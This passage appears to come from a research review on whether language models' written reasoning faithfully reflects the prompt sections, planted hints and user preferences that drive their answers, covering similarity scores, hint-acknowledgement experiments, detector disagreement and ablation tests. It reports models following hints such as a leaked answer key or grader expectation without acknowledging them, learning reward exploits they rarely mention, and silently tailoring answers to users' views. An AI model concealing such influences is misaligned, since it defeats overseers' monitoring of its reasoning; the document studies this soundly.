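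A second language model classified the strategy in each text without being told whether the models had to match each other's answers or avoid matching. Strategies suited to matching became 68 percentage points more common when the models had to match, and strategies suited to avoiding rose by the same amount when they had to avoid. The models' behaviour changed in the same directions, but by less. The rate at which two copies of a model gave the same answer rose from 58% to 72% when they had to match, and fell to 27% when they had to avoid.

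These changes are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the models ignored their own reasoning. A model that already agrees with its copy 58% of the time has less room to improve, and a good strategy can fail. But the models had plenty of room to improve when they had to avoid each other, since human players gave the same answer only 4% of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably have expected the models to do better.

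Some of the change in the text may also come from the model repeating its prompt. In the matching and avoiding tasks, the prompt mentions another player and a reward, and tells the model to think thoroughly. The free-picking prompt does none of this. Reasoning about what another player would choose is therefore partly a restatement of the task.

Two further experiments distinguish the models' reasoning text from their behaviour more clearly. In the main study, the prompt said that the other player was another language model. When Ballestero and colleagues changed this to an identical copy or another person, the models' reasoning about the other player changed accordingly. In the second experiment, they told models to think thoroughly before picking freely.

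| Change to the prompt | What the reasoning discussed | How often two copies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The other player is an identical copy | More often described the other player as a copy | Up 1.7 points when matching, down 2.0 points when avoiding |
| The other player is a person | More often described the other player as human | Up 0.9 points when matching (not statistically significant), up 1.2 points when avoiding |
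| "Think thoroughly", when picking freely | Little difference | Down from 57% to 45% |

Information about the other player clearly changed the reasoning but had little effect on the rate of agreement. The instruction to think thoroughly changed behaviour considerably, while the strategies in the text stayed much the same. A researcher who judged the two changes by their effect on the content of the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the information about the other player mattered more to behaviour.

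However, the agreement rate can stay the same when the answers change, as it would if both copies of a model switched from Paris to London. The small effects in the table therefore show that information about the other player hardly affected success in the game, but individual answers may have relied on it more.

The sentence analysis also depends on the models' vocabulary and on what their developers release. It does not cover GPT-4o or Gemma3-27B, because none of their sentences contained any of the selected terms. Gemma3-27B's behavior was nevertheless very unusual, as it agreed with its copy 93% of the time even when the aim was to differ. For some of the other models, developers release only a summary of the reasoning, so a similarity score measures what the summary kept.

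### Which reasons go with accurate predictions

When a simulation imitates real people, researchers can check whether the model's reasons accompany correct predictions. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for recommendations in *Mirroring Users*. Each prompt contained a user's profile, a history of past interactions and a list of items, and the model predicted which item the user chose. Before predicting, it described what had prompted the user to act, which features of the items were relevant, and how the user weighed them up.

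Wei, Guo and colleagues had the model summarise the key factors at each stage, merged similar terms, and examined how the factors related to prediction accuracy. Predictions were more accurate when the model cited "thematic preferences" than when it cited only "boredom". They were also more accurate when it described the user's decision as logical rather than intuitive, and when the descriptions of the user's motives and of the items were longer. The researchers took this as a sign that richer information about the decision helps the simulator.

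But easy cases could produce the same pattern. If a user has given high ratings to ten submarine films and the list contains an eleventh, the model has plenty to write about and an easy prediction. If nothing in the history relates to the list, the model may cite boredom and guess. The number of factors would then correlate with accuracy even if the written factors had no effect on the choice. The researchers would have to compare longer and shorter reasoning about the same user and list to separate these explanations.

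Their training experiments are better evidence that the descriptions are useful. They trained one version of a small model on users' choices alone and another on the choices plus written descriptions of the decision process. Each choice was among five items, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On news articles, the first version was right 25.7% of the time and the second 31.4%. Across seven other kinds of content, the figures were 48.3% and 53.9%. The descriptions helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the parts about the profile, the history or the items.

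In a consumer study, the models' reasons matched the product descriptions better than they matched the people. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, surveyed 94 women in India who had recently bought sunscreen. Each woman rated three new products and explained her ratings, for 282 explanations in total. Pandey and Jajoo used language models to code these explanations for seven kinds of reason, including price, trust in the evidence and natural ingredients. Each reason was coded as counting for the product, against it, or not at all.

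The coding rules guarded against mere repetition by counting a reason only if the respondent used it as one, not simply because the product had that feature. The coding models were also not given the ratings. When Pandey and Jajoo added the coded reasons to a statistical model of purchase intent, its average error fell from 0.86 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale. The women's stated reasons therefore contained information about their ratings, even though the women gave them after rating the products.

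Pandey and Jajoo then asked a language model to predict the reasons from each woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product description. On 30 deliberately difficult cases, the model predicted 62.5% of the reasons the women had given, but only 21% of the reasons it predicted matched theirs. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of reasons averaged 0.20. A reason counted as a match whether or not the model correctly judged it as being for or against the product.

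A model that lists most of a product's advertised features would get this kind of result, because it would name many of the real reasons along with many false ones. Pandey and Jajoo call this problem "concept echoing" and found that it was the most common failure. In their example, a woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a model may count them in the product's favour because the description presents them as an advantage.

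The echoed reasons were worse than useless for predicting what the women would buy. On the same 30 cases, the statistical model had the following average errors:

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| The woman's own reasons | 1.28 |
| No reasons | 1.76 |
| Reasons taken at random from other women's answers | 1.85 |
| The language model's predicted reasons | 2.28 |

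A woman rejects a sunscreen because she doubts its plant-based ingredients, while a model recommends it because of them. A similarity score would not have revealed this disagreement. Both texts repeat words from the product description, so both would score highly against the options.

The study compares the model's reasons with the women's reasons, which doesn't show whether the model's reasons are faithful. A model that repeats the selling points may also rely on them when it rates the product. If so, a high similarity between its reasoning and the options would correctly indicate what influenced the model, but it would be a mistake to treat that as an explanation of what influences buyers. In the commuter example, reasoning that repeatedly mentions the train's advertised speed might accurately reflect why the model chose the train, even though the real teacher would have stayed on the bus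 because of the fare.

### Overlap that the instructions or the training require

In some simulations, the reasoning text resembles a section of the prompt because the designers instructed the model to mention what that section contains. The heating simulation in *Negotiating Comfort*, for example, instructs models to mention their traits. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what a particular person would do, similarly requires them to refer to the person's history. Its prompt requests an immediate reaction and a considered one, and the output format includes a field for the memories associated with the reaction. The test computes accuracy from the final choice alone, so the memories a model cites do not affect its score.

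Training can have the same effect without any instruction in the prompt. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict what people do on Kuaishou. They designed a template in which the reasoning discusses the user's profile, the user's state as inferred from the history, and how well the current content fits, then says whether the decision is rational or random and gives the answer. The first three steps correspond closely to the role profile, the history and the options in the prompt. A model that has learned this template will therefore produce reasoning that resembles all three sections in almost every run, whichever of them it relies on.

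Chen and colleagues' method of producing training examples adds to the problem. A larger model wrote the reasoning for 9,881 examples based on the behaviour of 200 users. For yes-or-no actions, such as liking a video, it had to predict the outcome without help. For viewing times, it received a rough range that contained the true value. For messages to customer service, it received the user's message and had to write reasoning that led to it. The small models therefore learned partly from explanations of answers that the larger model already had. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of after-the-fact rationalisation and say that the reasoning is not direct evidence of how users think.

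Reasoning that follows a template can still affect the answer. Chen and colleagues retrained one model several times, each time leaving a different step out of the template. Without the step about the history, its score on yes-or-no actions fell from 28.8 to 19.7. Without the step about the profile, its score on messages fell from 41.0 to 32.0. The prompt still contained both the history and the profile, so writing about them seems to have helped in itself. The researchers had not yet repeated the training to check these results, and one looks odd, because yes-or-no predictions were worse without the history step than without any template.

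A template therefore makes the amount of overlap uninformative, even when the text matters. If every piece of reasoning must contain a paragraph about the profile, researchers can't use the presence of that paragraph to tell whether the profile was decisive in a given run. Differences within the template may be more informative. For example, a researcher could check whether the step about how well the content fits, or the final statement, refers back to the profile.

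Reasoning text can also overlap with the prompt because a memory system has put the model's earlier reasoning there. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what people will do next on their phones, using a month of data from 20 users. The system stores reasoning that led to good predictions and retrieves it in similar situations. If a simulated commuter worked this way, a sentence about late buses might match the history in the prompt because the model wrote the same sentence last week. Researchers should score retrieved reasoning and the record of events as separate sections.

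### Similarity scores alongside a test of dependence

One project measured how similar the reasoning was to the prompt and also tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning. Its first version was *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, described earlier. The revised paper, *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026), keeps the score of surface features in an appendix and bases its conclusions on interventions inside the models.

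The score runs from 0 to 100 and is meant to indicate the risk of manipulation. It is based partly on phrases in the reasoning that fall into 19 categories, such as planning to deceive or hiding a goal. It also uses two embedding similarities, one between the prompt and the reasoning and one between the reasoning and the answer, and a measure of how far the text can be compressed, since formulaic text compresses well.

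The researchers compared this score under an ordinary prompt and one that said the reasoning would be monitored. Signs of manipulation increased on average under the second prompt. But that prompt also told the model to raise considerations about evaluators and strategy, so the model was partly following instructions. Because the score combines similarity with the other features, a higher score doesn't indicate whether the reasoning had moved closer to the prompt or further from it. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe the features as "heuristic triage tools" and warn that they can raise false alarms and miss subtle cases.

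The project had what it needed to test directly whether similarity predicts dependence, but the revised paper doesn't report such a test. It would involve computing the similarity between prompt and reasoning for many questions, then checking whether the answers depended more on the reasoning where the similarity was higher. Even a clear result would concern only the link between the reasoning and the answer. To learn whether similarity to the history indicates reliance on the history, a researcher would also have to change the history.

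### What can be learned without changing anything

Researchers can read the reasoning to establish what it discusses and how that differs between models. If they assign the instructions at random, they can also establish that the instructions changed the discussion. Explaining the model's choice from the same texts is harder.

Suppose the commuter model answers one prompt 1,000 times. It picks the train in 90% of the runs whose reasoning mentions the late buses, and in 60% of the others. In the recommendation study, an easier case or a different history could explain such a gap, but here all the runs share the same prompt. Unless the gap is due to chance, it must come from something in the sampled text.

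The mention of the late buses need not be what influenced the choice. A run may open with "the train looks better" and then bring up the late buses as support. In that case, the opening would have influenced both the choice and the mention of the buses, and deleting the sentence about the buses would not change the choice. Researchers can look for this pattern by recording the order of the sentences, but to rule it out they would have to edit the reasoning, as Fish and colleagues did.

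The gap of 30 percentage points also doesn't measure the history's total effect. The late buses were in the prompt for all 1,000 runs, including those whose reasoning never mentioned them, and may have made the model more likely to choose the train in every run. Measuring the total effect would require comparison runs in which the buses were on time, and there were none.

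## Experiments that plant a hint and check whether the reasoning admits it

In a hint experiment, the researcher adds a short cue to the prompt, which is a simpler input than the history of late buses. The researcher runs the model with and without the cue, a comparison that a stored log lacks, to see whether the cue changes the model's answer, and then checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

### How the test works

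The basic test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is usually a single rate:

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

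Suppose the commuter model picks the bus. The researcher adds the line "A transport expert recommends the train" and runs the prompt again. This time the model picks the train, and its reasoning discusses only journey times. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint probably changed the choice, even though the reasoning doesn't mention it. Researchers can detect this unmentioned reliance by comparing the two answers, whatever the reasoning contains.

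A model may also change its answer between runs by chance. When a question has four options, a researcher can estimate how often this happens by counting moves to the two options that the model didn't choose at first and the hint didn't name. If 30 of 100 answers move to the hinted option and 3 move to each of the other two, then about 3 of the 30 probably moved by chance.

Like the test by Zhou and colleagues, this one misses weaker influence. If a hint makes the train only somewhat more likely, the answer often stays the same and the third step excludes the case.

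Many papers call the acknowledgement rate "faithfulness", but a faithful account must do more than name the right input. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful, since the hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never names it.

### The first experiments

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased their prompts in several ways, such as by including worked examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. The bias shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning rarely mentioned it.

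Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions given to reasoning models (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). They corrected for answers that changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

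Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Claude's rate was 44% lower, in relative terms, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA than on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, and R1's was 32% lower. The researchers also trained models in settings where an exploit earned a high score. The models learned to use the exploit, but in most settings they almost never mentioned it.

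### Twelve open-weight models

Young used the same six kinds of hint in the study of twelve open-weight models described earlier. The study paired 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA with each hint, for 41,832 runs including those without hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, which avoids the problem that a model given a correct hint may find the right answer by itself on the second attempt.

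Depending on the model, the hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers on average. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. For the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt, the results were:

| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
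| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% |

Models least often acknowledged hints that appeal to an expert or to the model's own earlier answer, although Young had expected the lowest rates for subtle hints, such as the metadata tags. They most often acknowledged hints that involve cheating. Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss ethical violations explicitly.

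Acknowledgment rates varied widely around these averages. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall, but only 16.7% of the consistency hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints and 24.2% of the sycophancy hints. Model size explained little of the variation, as two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

Of the five hints, the consistency hint is the most like a history section because it reports an earlier choice. Its low acknowledgement rate suggests that a model may rely on a record of its past behaviour without mentioning it in its reasoning. But one sentence about a previous answer differs greatly from a list of bus trips, and the rate depends heavily on how the researcher detects acknowledgement, as shown below.

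For the sixth hint, Young reordered the options so that the target answer always came first, which influenced the answer in only 186 cases. This hint added no text for the reasoning to repeat, so neither a search for repeated words nor a similarity score can detect it. If listing the train before the bus makes the model more likely to pick the train, for example, neither method would show that.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The data don't show how much each difference contributed, so neither figure can serve as a general estimate of how often R1's reasoning acknowledges its influences.

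### Newer models

The test became harder to apply to some later models. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model, that the model used planted hints much less often than its predecessors. This left fewer cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In later system cards, the company said it lacked a workable replacement for the test.

Newer models still follow some hints, however. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. The hints that required computation rarely changed the answer, so this result doesn't show that models acknowledge such hints when they do use them.

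Dhoot also separates how often a model follows hints from how often it conceals the ones it follows. A model that rarely follows hints may conceal few in total, even if its reasoning almost never mentions the ones it follows. A model that follows hints constantly could have the same acknowledgement rate but conceal many more.

It can be hard to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint. In one example, Opus 4.8 concludes that the answer to a biology question should be A, then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The sentence doesn't mention a hint, but a reader can tell that something other than the biology is influencing the model to choose D.

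### Reasoning text and final answers

Zhou and colleagues found that most frontier models seldom mentioned, in their final answers, the suggestions that had influenced them. The models' reasoning might still mention these suggestions. To check, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for hint-related keywords, using nearly the same cases as the twelve-model study.

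| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning text | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A keyword appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases and in the final answer in about 33%. A researcher who compared only the final answer with the prompt would miss many mentions. The gap varied widely between models. Mentions of the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

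Much of the gap arises because the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and many final answers were just a single letter. In its reasoning on one question, GPT-OSS-120B quoted the hint about unauthorised access, and it then answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1, given the same question, explained in its answer that it had taken the letter from the hint. A single letter gives no reasons at all, so it isn't evidence that the model left out the hint in particular.

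Other answers are more misleading. In a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, the hint pointed to the wrong option, D. R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its final answer supported D with the argument that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine and so have fewer of the minerals that encrust catheters. This argument closely resembles the question and the options, but it did not appear in the model's reasoning.

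The keyword counts are approximate. The list for the consistency hint included "consistent", so a sentence such as "option C is consistent with the symptoms" would count as an acknowledgement. The metadata list included "source", and the grader list included "evaluation". Reasoning is also usually much longer than the final answer, so everyday words have more chances to match. But the search would miss a paraphrase such as "someone knowledgeable" for "the professor".

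For the sycophancy hint, the result depends heavily on the method. The keyword search found a mention of the professor in the reasoning, the answer or both in 97.6% of cases. In the twelve-model study, the judge had classified the reasoning as acknowledging this hint in only 53.9% of cases.

### How word matching goes wrong

Word matching can count an acknowledgement that isn't there or miss one that is. Suppose the commuter prompt contains the line "A transport expert recommends the train", and the detector searches for "expert" and "recommend". Each of these invented passages ends with the choice of the train:

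| Reasoning | Match? | Role of the hint in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "An expert recommends the train, but that tells me nothing about this teacher. She wants a reliable trip, and the train is rarely late." | Yes | Mentioned and dismissed |
| "Someone who knows the network well has already worked this out, so I'll go with the train." | No | Given as the reason |
| "She's no expert on timetables, so she'll want the simplest trip. That's the train." | Yes | None |

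The first passage mentions the hint, so a match is correct if the researcher is counting mentions. It is an error only if the researcher takes it to mean that the reasoning gives the hint as a reason. The second passage uses the hint in different words, and the third matches by accident.

Accidental matches occur in real data too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases in which a hint had led a model to the right answer without appearing in the reasoning. The researchers discarded three cases in which the reasoning deferred to the hint, then searched the rest for any remaining references to it. The only matches were phrases like "we are told that", which restated the problem, and general uses of "you".

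Embedding similarity might catch the paraphrase in the second passage, but it is not sensitive enough to negation to solve the problem in the first. A language model judge can handle both, but it needs a criterion for what counts as acknowledging a hint.

### Three detectors on the same cases

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the 10,276 influenced cases from the twelve-model study:

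- *Pattern matching* searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of cases as acknowledged.
- *The pipeline* accepted every case that matched a pattern and sent the others to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It counted 82.6%.
- *The independent judge*, Claude Sonnet 4, read every case and decided whether the reasoning used the hint as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7%.

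The pipeline's judges didn't see cases that had already matched a pattern, so they could add acknowledgements but never remove one. As a result, the pipeline applied a looser standard to some cases than to others. The judges also saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, while two models typically wrote more than 3,000 tokens. They could therefore miss the point where a model switched to the hinted answer, which for some models comes only at the end. Step-3.5-Flash, for example, worked out the correct answer to an anatomy question, noted that the answer key gave a different one, and chose the key's answer.

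The three totals are fairly close, but agreement on individual cases is much lower. The table compares the pipeline with the independent judge. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Hint | Pipeline | Judge | Cases only the pipeline accepted | Cases only the judge accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
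| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

For sycophancy, the two detectors agreed on 56.5% of cases. Given how often each accepted a case, they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. For the grader hint, they disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases, but most of these disagreements cancelled out, so their overall rates differ by only three percentage points.

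The paper's figures for pattern matching are not fully consistent. Its rates by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82%, while its rates by model imply the stated 74.4%. The comparison between the pipeline and the judge doesn't have this problem.

#### Mention and dependence

Young attributes most of the disagreement to the two methods measuring different things. Pattern matching checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint at all, which Young calls *lexical mention*. The independent judge assesses *epistemic dependence*, meaning whether the hint serves as a reason for the conclusion.

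In a typical case, the reasoning mentions that the professor suggested B, then describes B as the result of an independent analysis of the chemistry. Pattern matching counts this as an acknowledgement of the hint, but the judge does not, because the reasoning presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

The experiment gives a reason to doubt that claim of independence, because the model chose a different answer without the hint. Unless the answer changed by chance, the professor's opinion influenced it, so the reasoning is misleading when it mentions the opinion as incidental.

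Epistemic dependence is still a property of the text, so it differs from reliance, for which the evidence is the change of answer.

The judge can also count phrases as mentions of the hint when pattern matching does not. In one example, the model writes that answer D fits "the expected format". No pattern matched this phrase, but the judge classified it as an indirect reference to the metadata tags. That may be right, but the phrase could also refer to the format of the question.

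A similarity score is closer to pattern matching, since it measures whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In the sycophancy cases, it would probably detect the professor's suggestion in the reasoning far more often than the judge's rate of 53.9%.

#### Rankings and errors

The choice of detector also changed which models appeared most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under the judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The two rankings broadly agreed (correlation 0.67), but with only twelve models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. In the twelve-model study, Young had described the relative rankings as stable.

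Overall rankings also depend on which hints each model followed. About half of GPT-OSS-120B's influenced cases came from the grader hint, which models usually acknowledged. A model that mostly followed consistency hints could have a lower overall rate even if it acknowledged each kind of hint as often as GPT-OSS-120B did. Comparing models separately for each hint avoids this problem.

Young had no human labels, so the error rates of the detectors are unknown. Their disagreement shows that they can't all be measuring the same thing accurately, but it doesn't show which is closer to a careful human reading. The missing error rates matter because

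measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

where the hit rate is the share of real acknowledgements that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 90% and reports that 69.7% of cases acknowledge the hint. If its false-alarm rate is 20%, the true rate is about 71%. If its false-alarm rate is 50%, the true rate is about 49%. A researcher can estimate both error rates by having people label a random sample of cases, including some that the judge rejected.

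### Missing cases

The acknowledgement rate covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer. To judge whether an answer relied on an input that the reasoning mentions, a researcher also needs to know how often reasoning mentions inputs that made no difference.

Suppose a hint changes the answer in 300 of 1,000 runs, and the reasoning mentions it in 80% of those. Whether a mention is useful evidence depends on the other 700 runs:

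| Mentions when the hint makes no difference | Runs that mention the hint | Of these, runs in which it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 + 70 = 310 | 77% |
| 60% | 240 + 420 = 660 | 36% |

Before reading the reasoning, the chance that the hint changed the answer is 30%. If the reasoning mentions the hint, that chance rises to 77% in the first row but only 36% in the second, even though the acknowledgement rate is 80% in both.

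Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's final answers named influential and non-influential suggestions almost equally often. Like other tests of this kind, the twelve-model study selects the influenced cases before checking the reasoning, so its headline rates can't show whether mentions in reasoning text are more informative than mentions in final answers.

### From one-line hints to profiles and histories

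A planted hint is convenient to test because it is short and points to a single answer, so the researcher knows which words to look for and which change of answer would count as influence. With a typical history or role profile, the researcher knows neither. For example, three of the commuter's last five bus trips were bad and two were good. Her profile mentions her concern about spending, which is a reason to choose the bus, along with details that don't clearly support either option. The model may weigh several of these facts together, even if none of them would change the answer alone.

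Hints are also artificial. Few real prompts state that someone stole the answer key, and the model may mention such an unusual sentence more often than an ordinary record of late buses. The quiz questions have correct answers, which the hints contradict, while a commuter can reasonably choose either the bus or the train. The rates at which reasoning admits a hint in these experiments may therefore not apply to simulated decisions.

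Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used more realistic prompts. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, and asked for a view or advice on a related issue. The information came from a user profile, emails, work chat, personal notes or browsing history. It was either an explicit summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a request for recent emails.

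The researchers compared each answer with one from a run without the information. They kept a case only if the answer took a stance and the model had taken no firm position in the comparison run. A judge then checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and, separately, whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Reasoning that mentioned the preference without stating such a decision didn't count, so this test is stricter than one that only requires a mention.

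Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's preference, depending on the type of information and how it reached the model. Some of these matches may be coincidence, because the information favoured each side of an issue equally often, so a model that tended towards one side would sometimes match the preference anyway.

Among the answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated the decision to tailor more often when the preference was explicit than when they had to infer it. They also stated it more often when the information was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. Difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't seem to explain the gap between explicit and inferred preferences. Eleven of the models identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time when given only the material, and a gap of 13–14 percentage points remained after the researchers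 adjusted for how clear the models found it.

For the commuter prompt, this suggests that a model may be less likely to say it is using a list of late trips than to say it is using a sentence such as "she dislikes unreliable buses". The raw material also differed from the summaries in wording and format, which limits the comparison. Still, it suggests that acknowledgement rates for one-line hints may overstate how often models acknowledge information they have to infer.

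Asking the models to acknowledge their sources did not reliably help. When the researchers instructed them to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in unstated influence between user messages and tool results narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated influence increased in the user-message condition.

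A second test measured how much the reasoning helps someone detect the influence. The researchers gave another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the prompt and the final answer, first without the reasoning and then with it, and asked it to score how far the answer was tailored to a preference. With the reasoning, the model ranked a case in which the answer followed the preference above one from the comparison group 71–73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This was less than two percentage points better than without the reasoning. A weaker model improved slightly more, by two to three points.

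These results also depend on automated judges. A second judge reproduced the main patterns, and its chance-corrected agreement with the first on whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor was 0.75. However, the second judge found such statements more often for every model. Gema and colleagues note that both judges followed the same instructions, so they could share the same errors.

In one case they describe, a user in Ohio asked for arguments to make at a meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. A tool returned some of the user's earlier messages, including a question about volunteering with the International Rescue Committee near Dayton, a comment on refugees who started businesses in Cleveland, and an angry remark that the United States had abandoned its Afghan allies. GPT-OSS-120B gave a one-sided set of arguments for resettlement and an outline for a speech. In its reasoning,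 the model described the task as giving balanced talking points and never mentioned the user's views, so the judge found no acknowledgement.

Yet the reasoning mentions Cleveland, Dayton, the International Rescue Committee and obligations to allies, all of which appear in the earlier messages. A similarity score might therefore have detected the history where the judge found nothing. But the user's county is near Dayton and the committee is a well-known refugee organisation, so the model could have produced both names without the messages. The mention of Cleveland is stronger evidence that the model drew on them. A researcher could test how strong by counting how often the model mentions Cleveland when the messages are about something else.

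## Experiments that remove or change a prompt section

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a prompt section is to remove the section, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Hint experiments do this with a sentence that the researcher added, but researchers can also remove the role profile, the history or the options, which were already in the prompt.

Suppose the researcher runs several versions of the commuter prompt many times each, lets the model write new reasoning every time, and counts how often it picks the train. The effect of a change is

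effect = P(train | full prompt) − P(train | changed prompt)

With invented numbers, the results are:

| Prompt | Probability of the train | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.80 | |
| Role profile deleted | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| History deleted | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Option attributes blanked | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Here the history has the largest effect on the decision and the profile has almost none, even if the reasoning often mentions the teacher's spending. The effects need not add up to 0.80 because they are not shares of the decision.

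Small effects take many runs to measure. With 100 runs of each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to detect the effect of the history but not the effect of the profile. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 3,300 runs of each version.

The model should write new reasoning each time. If the researcher deletes the history but keeps the old reasoning about late buses, the model can still read about them there. The test would then measure only the history's direct effect on the answer.

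Averaging over many commuters can also hide the model's reliance on the profile. If the profile pushes thrifty commuters towards the bus and wealthy ones towards the train, its average effect may be zero even though it changes many choices. The researcher should look at the effect for each prompt before averaging.

### Deleting, neutralising or swapping

Deleting a section is simple, but it can damage the rest of the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the second sentence changes the meaning of "he" from Charlie to John. If the commuter prompt still refers to "the trips listed above" after the researcher has deleted them, the model may react to the broken reference.

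Without a profile, the model still simulates some commuter, and this default commuter may be much like the teacher. An effect of 0.02 would then mean that the teacher's profile leads to roughly the same choice as the default. A profile of a student or a surgeon might have a much larger effect.

Neutralising a section means replacing it with text that favours no option, such as "No trip records are available." This keeps the structure of the prompt intact, but neutral text can be hard to find. Records of five punctual bus trips, for example, would favour taking the bus.

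Swapping replaces the section with a different version, such as another commuter's history. The format and length stay about the same, so any change in the answer probably comes from the content. The effect depends on the replacement, and a single one may be unusual, so it is better to draw many at random and average the results. The same runs can also supply the mismatched baseline for a similarity score, which lets a researcher check whether sections with high scores also have large effects.

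The researcher can't delete the options entirely, because the model needs something to choose from, but can keep the names "bus" and "train" and blank the fares and journey times. The model then has to rely on the other sections and on general information about buses and trains from its training. In the example, it still picks the train 60% of the time.

Alternatively, the researcher can swap the attributes, so that the bus costs €4 and takes 25 minutes while the train costs €2 and takes 40. This keeps every number in the prompt and changes only which option it belongs to. Swapping fares and times separately is best. If the model gives 15 minutes the same weight as €2, swapping both at once leaves the two options equally attractive, and the choice may not change even though the model relies on both attributes.

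### Past choices, demographics and attitudes in a heating survey

Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, switched three prompt sections on and off. Their data came from 561 people in the UK who had answered questions about home heating. In one set of questions, for example, participants chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, which differed in cost, emissions and other attributes. Each set had six questions. The models had to predict a participant's sixth answer, and the researchers varied whether the prompt included:

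- the participant's first five choices, which correspond to the history
- socio-demographic details, such as household income, education and type of property
- statements about values and attitudes, such as how important it was to the participant to protect the environment

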